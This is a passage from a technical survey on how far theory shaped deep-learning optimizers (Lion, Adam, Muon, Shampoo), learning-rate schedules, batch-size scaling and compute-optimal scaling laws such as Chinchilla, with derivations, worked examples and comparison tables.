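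Adam counts as "prompted" by theory because it builds on AdaGrad, which came from a regret bound. But deep networks needed an optimizer that gradually forgets old gradients, and the bound no longer holds with that change. The original reason for AdaGrad, giving rare features larger steps, has held up better than the bound.

### An optimizer found by search

Lion had no derivation to depart from. In 2023 Xiangning Chen and colleagues ran an automated search over short programs and simplified the best one into an optimizer that keeps only the sign of an averaged gradient $\tilde m_t$:

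$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\left(\mathrm{sign}(\tilde m_t) + \lambda\theta_t\right)$$

The last term is weight decay. A different team supplied a theory later that year, which *Muon is a Nuclear Lion King* summarizes. The sign term moves a weight by at most $\eta$, while the decay moves it toward zero by $\eta\lambda|\theta|$, so the weight shrinks whenever $|\theta|$ exceeds $1/\lambda$. Lion therefore minimizes the loss subject to a limit of $1/\lambda$ on the size of every weight. The same framework covers the matrix optimizer Muon.

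Lion was explained only after it was designed, and only in part. The theory identifies the constrained problem Lion solves but doesn't show why Lion solves it quickly. With $\lambda=0.1$, the limit on each weight's magnitude is 10, hundreds of times larger than a typical starting weight in a wide layer, so the constraint may rarely matter.

### Training at the edge of stability

Whichever optimizer the developer picks needs a learning rate $\eta$, and classical theory sets an upper limit on it. On the loss $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$, whose curvature is $h$, one step of gradient descent multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta h$. The weight shrinks toward the minimum only if $h < 2/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.01$, the curvature must stay below 200. At 210, each step multiplies $\theta$ by $-1.1$, so the weight changes sign and grows in magnitude. Textbooks therefore recommend finding the largest curvature $L$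 anywhere on the loss and choosing a rate that is safe there. *Towards Guided Descent* (Nagwekar, 2025) gives the usual guarantee for convex losses, which requires $\eta \le 1/L$.

In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained real networks with gradients from the whole dataset and tracked the sharpness, here the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. It rose steadily until it reached $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, then hovered there for much of the remaining run. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer stretches. So the advice had the dependence backwards, because the curvature adjusts to the learning rate. Simon and colleagues list this behavior, called the "edge of stability", among the field's simple empirical laws.

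A third-order expansion explains why training doesn't blow up. Suppose the weights have swung a distance $x$ along the direction of greatest curvature $u$. With $S$ for the sharpness, the gradient there is approximately

$$\nabla L + S x\,u + \tfrac12 x^2\,\nabla S$$

The middle term changes sign with every swing, so it averages out. Because $x^2$ is always positive, the last term keeps pushing the weights toward lower sharpness. This push grows with the swings until the sharpness drops back and the swings die down.

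In a follow-up presented in 2025, Cohen, Alex Damian and colleagues turned this into an equation for the smoothed path of training, which they called a central flow:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta\left(\nabla L + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the average squared swing, set to the value that holds $S$ at $2/\eta$. The equation and its extensions to several unstable directions accurately predicted the paths of a range of networks. A similar flow for RMSProp showed that the optimizer benefits partly from steering toward regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps. These results describe training without batch noise. With small batches, the sharpness usually stays lower and does not settle at a predictable value.

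The textbook limit on the learning rate is still correct for a fixed curvature, but it was not adopted as a way to choose the rate for deep networks. The newer theory explains observed behaviour but has not yet replaced the search for a good rate.

### Schedules from convex theory

Developers also change the learning rate as training proceeds. Regret proofs traditionally required the rate to decay as $1/\sqrt t$, which Reddi and colleagues admit usually performs poorly. In practice, BERT's rate fell linearly after a warmup, and GPT-3's followed a cosine curve down to 10% of its peak. In many recent runs, the rate stays constant until a cooldown near the end.

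A later line of convex theory does better, because it bounds the loss of the final weights instead of the average loss along the way. Let $D$ be the starting distance from the best weights and $G$ the largest gradient. With learning rates $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_T$, the final loss exceeds the minimum by at most

$$\frac{D^2 + G^2\sum_t \eta_t^2}{2\sum_t\eta_t} \;+\; \frac{G^2}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\frac{\eta_k}{\sum_{t>k}\eta_t}\cdot\frac{\sum_{t\ge k}\eta_t^2}{\sum_{t\ge k}\eta_t}$$

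The last sum penalizes steps that are large compared with all the steps still to come. At a constant rate, it grows with the logarithm of $T$. For a run of 100,000 steps, the best constant rate gives a bound of about $3.6\,DG/\sqrt T$. Linear decay to zero lowers the bound to about $2\,DG/\sqrt T$ and allows a peak rate 3.6 times as high as the best constant rate.

Fabian Schaipp and colleagues compared this bound with real language-model training in 2025. The bound's curves closely resembled the measured losses, including the sudden drop when a cooldown begins. The researchers then used the bound to set the learning rate for extending a finished run and to convert the best rate for one schedule into the best rate for another. Both uses improved the training of models with 124 million and 210 million weights.

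The proof assumes convex losses and plain gradient steps, but these models have non-convex losses and developers train them with Adam-type optimizers, so the agreement needs explaining. Cooldowns also predate the bound's use here. But for extending a run, the calculation came first and gave a number that worked, so theory came close to steering design, though on small models.

Schedule-Free training, which Aaron Defazio and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes the need to fix the length of the run in advance. It keeps a fast-moving point $z$ and a running average $x$, and takes the gradient at a blend of the two:

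$$y_t = (1-\beta)z_t + \beta x_t, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\nabla L(y_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = \frac{t}{t+1}\,x_t + \frac{1}{t+1}\,z_{t+1}$$

The developer uses $x$ as the trained network. An early gradient shifts almost every $z$ in the average, while a late one shifts only the last few. A gradient's influence on $x$ therefore falls linearly with its position in the run, as it does under a straight-line schedule, no matter when the developer stops training.

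The method won a track of the 2024 AlgoPerf optimizer contest. But its guarantee for convex problems holds for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so it cannot explain why values around 0.9 work best on neural networks. It is fairest to say that theory prompted the method.

### When the batch size changes

A developer with more machines may want to multiply the batch size by $k$ and must then decide how to change the learning rate. In 2014 Alex Krizhevsky noted that, in theory, the rate should be multiplied by $\sqrt k$ to keep the noise in each step constant, but that multiplying it by $k$ worked better in practice. Krizhevsky could not explain the discrepancy. Priya Goyal and colleagues at Facebook popularized the linear rule in 2017. They raised the batch size from 256 images to 8,192 and the learning rate from 0.1 to 3.2, added a warmup, and trained a standard image classifier in an hour with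 no loss of accuracy.

The theory should have compared one large step with the combined effect of the $k$ small steps it replaces. Let $g$ be the true gradient, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance for one example, $B$ the original batch size and $\eta$ the original learning rate. Under SGD, $k$ small steps move the weights by $k\eta g$ on average, with variance $k\eta^2\sigma^2/B$. A single step at batch size $kB$ and rate $k\eta$ has the same average and variance. This argument came after the linear rule, so the rule counts as "explained afterward".

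Adam needs a different rule because it divides by the size of the gradient. When noise dominates, that size is about $\sigma/\sqrt B$. The combined update from $k$ small-batch steps then has a mean of $k\eta g\sqrt B/\sigma$ and a variance of about $k\eta^2$. One step at batch size $kB$ matches both if its learning rate is $\sqrt k\,\eta$. Sadhika Malladi and colleagues derived this rule in 2022 from a continuous-time model of Adam and confirmed it on image and language models. A project that trained BERT with very large batches had already used square-root scaling in 2019, but it took the rule from the older noise argument, so the derivation still came before the practice. The square-root rule for Adam therefore fits "steered" when noise outweighs the true gradient.

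Under the 2022 derivation, $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$ should also be multiplied by $k$, so that each average covers the same number of examples as before. For a batch 16 times smaller, this raises $\beta_2$ from 0.95 to 0.9969. A rule of thumb from 2025 language-model experiments, recommended in Zhang's thesis, is to raise $\beta_2$ to the power $k$, which gives 0.9968.

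## Using the matrix structure of the weights in Shampoo and Muon

Adam treats a layer's weights as a list of unrelated numbers and gives each its own step size. But the weights form a matrix, and they affect later layers only through the product of that matrix and the layer's input. Two newer optimizers, Shampoo (2018) and Muon (2024), use this structure. Muon has replaced Adam for most of the weights in several of the largest open-weight language models, and its central step can be derived in a few lines.

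### Steepest descent under a chosen norm

Let $G$ be the gradient for a weight matrix. A small change $\Phi$ to the weights changes the loss by about

$$\langle G,\Phi\rangle = \sum_{ij} G_{ij}\Phi_{ij}$$

This estimate has no minimum, because doubling a helpful $\Phi$ doubles the predicted fall in the loss. The developer therefore has to limit the size of the step, and a matrix has several measures of size, or norms. Steepest descent under a norm means solving

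$$\min_{\|\Phi\|\le\eta}\ \langle G,\Phi\rangle$$

*Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sets out which optimizer each norm gives, following a 2024 paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, gives a step along $-G$, as in gradient descent. The max norm, which is the largest absolute value of any entry, gives sign descent, which is also what Adam becomes without its running averages.

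The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen an input. Limiting it limits how much one step can change the layer's output, which is a sensible thing to control. To find the best step under this norm, write the gradient as a singular value decomposition:

$$G = U\Sigma V^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term takes the part of the input that lies along the direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and sends it out along $u_i$. All these directions have length 1, and a step with spectral norm $\eta$ cannot stretch $v_i$ beyond $\eta$, so

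$$\langle G,\Phi\rangle = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i^\top\Phi v_i \ \ge\ -\eta\sum_i\sigma_i$$

The step $\Phi = -\eta\,UV^\top$ reaches this bound. The matrix $UV^\top$ keeps the gradient's singular vectors and replaces every singular value with 1, an operation called orthogonalization.

Take a gradient with singular values 10 and 0.1:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix}5.05 & 4.95\\ 4.95 & 5.05\end{pmatrix}$$

The large singular value corresponds to the direction $(1,1)$ and the small one to $(1,-1)$. All four entries are positive and almost equal, so sign descent moves all four weights by the same amount, and its update has no component in the second direction. Orthogonalization turns this gradient into the identity matrix. If each update has a spectral norm of $\eta$, the updates compare as follows, in multiples of $\eta$.

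| Update | Movement along (1, 1) | Movement along (1, −1) | Predicted fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 0.01 | 10.001 |
| Sign descent | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Orthogonalized | 1 | 1 | 10.1 |

Orthogonalization treats the second direction very differently but adds only 1% to the predicted fall. It has a large advantage only when there are many weak directions. With one singular value of 10 and a thousand of 0.1, the predicted falls are 110 for the orthogonalized step and 11 for gradient descent. Real training looks more like this second case. Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, tracked the averaged gradients of language models and found one singular value far larger than the others, often by a factor of ten or more, and the rest close to zero.

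### Shampoo's route to the same update

Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer, who had also helped invent AdaGrad, reached nearly the same update from a different starting point. AdaGrad keeps one sum of squared gradients for each weight. A fuller version would also record how the gradients of every pair of weights vary together, but for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs that table would have about 280 trillion entries. Shampoo replaces it with two tables of 17 million entries each, one for the layer's outputs and one for its inputs:

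$$L = \sum_t G_tG_t^\top,\qquad R=\sum_t G_t^\top G_t,\qquad \Phi = -\eta\,L^{-1/4}\,G\,R^{-1/4}$$

If $L$ and $R$ contain only the current gradient, they equal $U\Sigma^2U^\top$ and $V\Sigma^2V^\top$. Their inverse fourth roots then each contribute a factor of $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which together cancel $\Sigma$, so the update becomes $-\eta\,UV^\top$.

Like AdaGrad, Shampoo came with a guarantee for convex losses. It needed adjustments, such as taking its step length from another optimizer, to match Adam on real networks. Magakyan and colleagues know of no frontier-scale model trained with it.

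### Orthogonalizing with matrix multiplications

Muon averages the gradient over recent steps and orthogonalizes the average. An exact decomposition of every weight matrix at every step would be far too slow, so Muon uses Newton–Schulz iteration. It divides the averaged gradient by its Frobenius norm, which puts every singular value between 0 and 1, and then applies this formula five times:

$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^\top)X + c\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

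The formula uses only matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do quickly. It leaves $U$ and $V$ unchanged and turns each singular value $s$ into $as+bs^3+cs^5$. With the coefficients $(2, -1.5, 0.5)$, every positive singular value converges to 1, but a small one only about doubles at each step.

Keller Jordan, who developed Muon, wanted small singular values to rise faster. Experiments showed that the final singular values could be off by as much as 0.3 without harming training, so Jordan gave up exact convergence and searched for coefficients with the largest workable $a$, arriving at $(3.4445, -4.7750, 2.0315)$. Here is what both sets of coefficients do to the example, whose singular values are about 1 and 0.01 after the division.

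| Step | Large value, first set | Small value, first set | Large value, tuned set | Small value, tuned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With the tuned coefficients, the singular values never settle at 1, but after five steps the two values are equal, and the learning rate can absorb their common factor of 0.7. In a larger matrix, the values end up scattered around 1.

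Very small singular values remain small, because five tuned steps can multiply a value by at most about 485. One that starts at 0.0001 stays below 0.05. Magakyan and colleagues found that typical singular values shrink as models grow, and in some late layers they shrink almost in inverse proportion to the number of weights. Five steps may therefore be too few for those layers in a very large model, and DeepSeek-V4 uses ten.

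In one idealized setting, the approximation changes the solution that training reaches. Earlier theorems had shown that when a linear rule can separate the data perfectly, training a linear classifier with exact orthogonalization finds the separating rule with the widest margin as measured by the spectral norm. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that Muon as developers run it instead converges to the same rule as gradient descent. The software adds $10^{-7}$ to the gradient's norm before dividing by it, so once the gradient is much smaller than that, the division no longer brings gradients to a common size. This probably matters little in practice, because a language model's loss never gets close to zero, but it shows that a theorem about exact orthogonalization may not apply to Muon.

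### The order of events

The update is nine years older than Muon. In 2015 David Carlson and colleagues orthogonalized gradients to train restricted Boltzmann machines, an early kind of generative network, and in a second paper applied the idea to ordinary feedforward networks. They computed the decompositions directly and did not use momentum, which averages gradients over steps. Shampoo followed in 2018. In 2022 Mark Tuddenham and colleagues orthogonalized each gradient and then averaged the results. In their best setup, well-tuned SGD with momentum still outperformed this method.

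*Old Optimizer, New Norm*, which Bernstein and Newhouse posted in September 2024, showed that Shampoo without its running sums is steepest descent under the spectral norm. An appendix recommended computing the update with Newton–Schulz iteration. Jordan announced an orthogonalizing optimizer on October 4, and on October 15 it set a record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. In a post on Muon later that year, Jordan acknowledged receiving the paper from Bernstein and Newhouse, and said that Bernstein had been posting about spectral-norm descent for several months before Muon existed. Bernstein and Newhouse also write in *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* that Muon used their methods.

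Bernstein's *Deriving Muon* (2025) presents the whole design as a consequence of choosing the right norm. On its own, it is poor evidence that theory came first, because it appeared after Muon had succeeded, but the documents from 2015 to September 2024 settle the question.

Theory supplied the orthogonalized update, a fast way to compute it, and a reason to treat the embedding layer differently. The speedrun experiments determined much of the rest, including averaging before orthogonalizing, the tuned coefficients, a look-ahead form of momentum, and separate updates for the three matrices that an attention layer applies to its input. They also showed that the output layer trains better with Adam, which Jordan could not derive from the theory. Jordan's explanation of why orthogonalization helps was partly a guess based on looking at the updates. A few directions accounted for nearly all of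 each update, so Jordan suggested that weak but useful directions might be getting too little movement.

### How much faster is it?

Muon cut the speedrun record by a factor of 1.35. The competition is better evidence than most papers on new optimizers, which often compare against a badly tuned Adam. Adam takes less time per step than Muon, so anyone who could tune Adam to make as much progress per step would have taken the record by switching back. Seven researchers set the next twelve records, all with Muon.

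In 2024, a distributed version of Shampoo won the AlgoPerf track that allowed entrants a limited hyperparameter search. The contest measured the time each optimizer took to reach fixed targets on a varied set of tasks, so the extra computation in each Shampoo step counted against it.

In 2025 the Chinese lab Moonshot reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW. Moonshot added weight decay and changed the step size. For a matrix with $A$ rows and $B$ columns, the typical entry of $UV^\top$ is $1/\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$, or 1/64 for a square matrix of width 4,096. Moonshot multiplies the update by $0.2\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$, which makes the typical entry 0.2, close to that of an AdamW update, so developers can reuse AdamW's learning rate and weight decay. Bernstein's derivation instead recommends multiplying by $\sqrt{A/B}$, which doesn't change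 the update for a square matrix of any size. PyTorch offers Moonshot's rule and Jordan's original rule, which is similar to Bernstein's, and uses Jordan's by default.

The most careful comparison, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), found a smaller advantage. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately and compared them only at the end of training, because the ranking of two optimizers can reverse as the learning rate falls. The fastest optimizers all multiplied the gradient by matrices, as Muon and Shampoo do, but their speedup over AdamW shrank from 1.4 times for models with 100 million weights to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. The best optimizer also depended on the amount of data. According to *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, a Weights & Biases report on the same project, Muon led when models trained on about 20 tokens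 per weight, but SOAP, a descendant of Shampoo, overtook it at eight times that amount or more.

Developers still use Muon for large models, although its speedup would be negligible at hundreds of billions of weights if it kept shrinking at that rate. Magakyan and colleagues list Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it, and *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds Qwen3.8-Flash. The developers of these models had a strong financial reason to choose a good optimizer, but probably none of them trained a full-size model both with and without Muon. Muon also uses less memory than Adam, because it keeps one running average per weight instead of two, so a lab might prefer it even if it were only slightly faster.

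### Is accurate spectral descent the reason?

If Muon works because it follows the steepest direction under the spectral norm, an optimizer that follows that direction more accurately should do better. Frans, Abbeel and Levine (2025) tested this in *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?*, using a language model with 162 million weights. They gave every optimizer the same starting weights and data order, and tuned four hyperparameters separately for each. The optimizers included SOAP, which rotates the gradient into the directions given by Shampoo's tables and then applies Adam there, and AdaMuon, which adds Adam's division by typical gradient size after orthogonalizing.

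| Optimizer | Final test loss | Training time relative to Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Sign descent with momentum | 3.006 | 1.0 |
| Adam | 2.982 | 1.0 |
| Muon | 2.964 | 1.07 |
| Shampoo, tables refreshed every 10 steps | 2.963 | 3.2 |
| AdaMuon | 2.950 | 1.07 |
| SOAP, directions refreshed every 100 steps | 2.946 | 1.2 |
| SOAP, directions refreshed every 10 steps | 2.939 | 3.1 |

Frans and colleagues then measured how even the singular values of each optimizer's update were by dividing the largest by the average. Muon's ratio was very close to 1, the value for perfect orthogonalization, while SOAP's was between 2 and 3 and Adam's was about 12. SOAP therefore followed the spectral direction less accurately than Muon but still reached a lower loss. Giving Muon more Newton–Schulz steps didn't close the gap.

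They argue that the missing ingredient is taking smaller steps where gradients are noisy, as Adam does. Adding this to Muon lowered the loss by 0.014, nearly as much as switching from Adam to Muon did (0.018). The speedrun has also moved to NorMuon, a variant with a similar correction, as the blogger varunneal describes. Because Adam already has this ingredient and Muon lacks it, comparing the two understates what orthogonalization contributes. In *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?*, a shorter account of the work, Frans (2025) suggests comparing Muon with sign descent, which also lacks it. The gap between those two is 0.042, the largest effect of any single change in the table.

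Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into Muon and Beyond*, varied the amount of flattening by replacing each singular value $\sigma$ with $\sigma^p$. In the example above, $p=1$ leaves the two directions 100 times apart, $p=\tfrac12$ leaves them 10 times apart, and $p=0$, which is Muon, makes them equal. Full flattening made plain momentum much more stable. But fully flattening Adam's update worked less well than partially flattening it, and did not beat ordinary Adam. Muon did not consistently beat Adam either. They trained without weight decay, which the large Muon runs use, and this may explain part of the disagreement with Frans and colleagues. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, showed that weight decay limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix under Muon, whereas under Lion it limits the size of each weight. The steepest-descent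 argument leaves out both this effect and momentum.

Magakyan and colleagues tested how many directions Muon needs to equalize by orthogonalizing only the strongest ones and discarding the rest. Keeping the top half did little harm. Keeping only the top quarter made training 10–20% less data-efficient, and keeping only the top tenth made it about 50% less so. Muon therefore doesn't need to equalize every direction, but it does need to equalize many more than the strongest few, which agrees with Jordan's guess about weak directions.

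Equal steps may not be the best allocation. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Allocation*, stopped training at several points and measured, on data not used for the update, how far the weights could usefully move along each singular direction. The useful step was small along the strongest direction, because the loss curves sharply there, and several times larger along most of the others. Gradient descent instead takes its largest step along the strongest direction. Adam reduces this imbalance and Muon removes it, which would explain why Adam trains language models better than gradient descent does, and Muon better than Adam. Wu, Yu and colleagues then kept Muon's step along the strongest direction and lengthened the others. In models with 124 million to 1 billion weights, this reached Muon's final loss with 13–24% fewer training tokens.

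That result is hard to reconcile with the original derivation. If the spectral norm were the right limit on a step, moving equally in every direction would be best, and moving farther in the weaker directions would exceed the limit. The derivation uses a linear estimate of the loss and has no term for curvature, which Wu and colleagues found differs between directions. The derivation can still be partly right. *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* (2026) cites a proof by Damek Davis and Dmitriy Drusvyatskiy that a spectral step reduces the loss more than a gradient step when the gradient spreads over more directions than the layer's input signals do.

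Another difficulty is that Muon's step length stays fixed as the gradient shrinks. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) gives a version of the derivation that penalizes long steps instead of forbidding them. This version multiplies $UV^\top$ by the sum of the gradient's singular values, so the step shrinks with the gradient. Carlson's 2015 method kept this factor, but Muon leaves it out. Shen and colleagues argue that Muon therefore moves quickly at first but overshoots near a solution unless the developer lowers the learning rate carefully. Based on experiments with small language models, they suggest switching to AdamW late in training.

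The spectral norm has been more useful as a guide to stability. Muon limits the spectral norm of each update, but only weight decay limits that of the weights. Xie and colleagues found that Muon's best learning rate still changed with model width, so they derived an optimizer that holds both norms fixed. This removed the dependence on width, and the new optimizer outperformed Muon and AdamW on models with up to 8 billion weights.

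Muon counts as "prompted". The derivation came first and, given the spectral norm, singled out $UV^\top$, and evening out the update does seem to help. But the best results come from optimizers that depart from exact spectral descent, so being the steepest step under that norm cannot fully explain why the update works. Shampoo also counts as "prompted", since it came from AdaGrad's convex theory and needed practical fixes before it could compete. The choice of Newton–Schulz iteration counts as "steered", because *Old Optimizer, New Norm* recommended it as a fast way to orthogonalize and Muon uses it for that purpose.

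## Dividing compute between model size, data and batch size

The same amount of compute can train a large network on little text or a smaller one on more. Choosing the wrong size can waste more compute than a better optimizer would save, which might be a tenth of the training budget, or a third in a good case. "Scaling theory" covers two kinds of work on this choice. Some researchers fit formulas to measured losses and extrapolate them, while others try to explain why the formulas hold. The fitted formulas have determined the size of several well-known language models, but the explanations mostly came later and have had very little effect on design.

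### Learning curves before language models

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, physicists used methods from the study of disordered materials to calculate how fast simple networks improve with more examples. Other researchers ran experiments, and *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) cites two such studies from 1989 and 1991.

In 1993 Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs used learning curves to choose which classifiers to train on a full database. Training every candidate on all the data took too much computation, so they trained each one on small subsets, fitted a curve to its test error, and extrapolated. The curve was a constant plus a power of the number of examples. They took this form from theory and estimated its constants from the measured errors.

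In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that error fell as a power law in the amount of training data for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. The exponents lay between about 0.07 and 0.35, whereas theory had suggested 0.5 or 1. With an exponent of 0.5, halving the error takes four times as much data, but with 0.07 it takes about 20,000 times as much.

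### From GPT-3 to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights. Given enough data, doubling the number of weights cut the loss by about 5%. They then worked out how to divide a growing amount of compute between model size and data. In their fits, the best number of weights $N$ grew as $C^{0.73}$ and the best number of training tokens $D$ grew as $C^{0.27}$, where $C$ is the compute, counted in arithmetic operations. By these fits, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

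Theory played a small part in this advice. Kaplan and colleagues chose their formula for the joint effect of $N$ and $D$ to meet three requirements, such as having the right limit when either grows without bound, but they considered its good fit to the data the most important justification. They also wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws.

The advice influenced the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight. DeepMind's Gopher followed with 280 billion weights and the same amount of text. Then Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that all of these networks were too big for their budgets. One of their three methods fitted the formula

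$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}$$

Here $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The next term is the loss added by having only $N$ weights, and the last is the loss added by training on only $D$ tokens.

The three-part form comes from a classical division of error in statistics. Hoffmann and colleagues compare the best network of a given size with the best possible predictor, and the trained network with that best network. This division is exact, but it does not imply that the terms are power laws, or that the last one depends on $D$ alone. For that, they relied on older results for simpler settings, which gave an exponent of 1/2 for the size of a two-layer network and at best 1/2 for the amount of data. Their fit gave $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, so the theory supplied the shape of the formula but not its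 exponents.

### The best split of a fixed budget

Training takes about six operations per weight per token. On the way forward, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass costs twice as much. The budget is therefore $C = 6ND$. Substituting $D = C/6N$ into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^\alpha} = \frac{\beta B}{D^\beta}$$

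At the best split, a one per cent increase in size lowers the loss by as much as a one per cent increase in data. Solving for $N$ gives

$$N_{\text{opt}} = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

If the two exponents are equal, whatever their value, $N$ and $D$ both grow as $\sqrt C$ and their ratio stays fixed. The classical value of 1/2 for both would therefore have given the right growth rule, even though it predicts the loss incorrectly.

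The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight. For a budget of $10^{24}$ operations, $6N \times 20N = 10^{24}$, so $N = \sqrt{10^{24}/120}$, or about 91 billion weights, and $D$ is about 1.8 trillion tokens. The fitted formula should give a similar answer, but with the constants published in 2022 it does not:

| Basis for the split of $10^{24}$ operations | Weights | Tokens | Tokens per weight |
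|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 20 |
| Formula, 2022 constants | 52 billion | 3.2 trillion | 62 |
| Formula, 2024 constants | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 18 |

The 2024 constants come from Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, who reported correcting errors in the original fit. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives both the original and the 2024 constants. Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods had already suggested a ratio of about 20 tokens per weight. They found the best model size directly at each of many budgets, without using the loss formula. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the ratio as an empirical calibration that does not follow cleanly from the fitted coefficients.

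Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures how much compute a bad split wastes by calculating how much a well-split run would need to reach the same loss. With the 2024 constants, a well-split run would need about half the compute DeepMind used to reach Gopher's loss.

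### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The 2020 runs all used one schedule that decayed over about 130 billion tokens, so a run that ended early never reached the low rates that improve the final loss. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) by analyzing over 900 training runs. They reproduced the earlier result, then corrected one feature at a time and measured the exponent $a$ in $N \propto C^a$ after each correction.

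| Setup, with corrections added in order | Exponent $a$ |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 setup | 0.84 |
| Counting the output layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Matching learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer and batch size for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The schedule accounted for very little of the gap. Warmup mattered more because it lasted 3,000 steps at every model size, which was longer than the small models should have trained in total. The extra training made it look as if a growing budget needed little extra data.

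Pearce and Song attribute most of the discrepancy to how Kaplan and colleagues counted weights. The 2020 paper left out the embedding layer because this made the curves cleaner, but in a tiny model that layer can hold most of the weights. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate results for models of the 2020 sizes, counted weights the 2020 way, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five real models with up to 4.6 million weights. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every weight and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

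The two investigations give the causes different weight, but both found that the learning-rate schedule mattered little. Hoffmann and colleagues were therefore right about how to divide compute between model size and data, but misidentified why the earlier paper had reached a different answer. For two years, several labs trained oversized models partly because of how that earlier paper counted weights and warmed up the learning rate for small networks. Nobody had a theory that predicted the exponents and so might have exposed the mistake.

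Extrapolation is still risky, because a formula that fits small runs well may not predict the best split for a large one. *Skaling* (2026) raises the sum of the formula's model and data terms to a free exponent. As compute grows, the best ratio of tokens to weights under this version moves away from the ratio under the ordinary formula, and the two differ by a factor of 100 at the scale of the largest runs.

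### Smaller models trained for longer

The 20-token rule minimizes the loss for a given training budget but does not account for the cost of using the model afterwards. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes how developers began to plan for that cost by training smaller models on more text than the rule recommends.

The 2024 constants show why training a smaller model on more data can save compute overall. At $10^{24}$ training operations, the best model has 96 billion weights. A model half that size reaches the same loss with 4.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 26% more training compute. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, so the smaller model makes up for the extra training compute after processing about 2.7 trillion tokens, and a popular chatbot soon processes more than that. The advantage has limits, since a model a quarter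 of the best size would need about 4.5 times the training compute to match the loss.

Some developers go much further than a factor of two. Kakao trained its μP-tuned model, which has 17 billion active weights, on 10 trillion tokens, or about 590 tokens per active weight. However, the 20-token rule comes from models that use every weight for every token.

### Where might the exponents come from?

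In 2020 Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed that the exponent depends on the dimension of the data, $d$, which is the number of independent ways the data vary. A photograph has many thousands of pixels, but for real photographs $d$ is far smaller. If a network with $N$ weights divides a $d$-dimensional space into about $N$ cells, each cell is about $N^{-1/d}$ wide. A straight-line approximation inside a cell has an error proportional to the width squared, so the squared error falls as $N^{-4/d}$.

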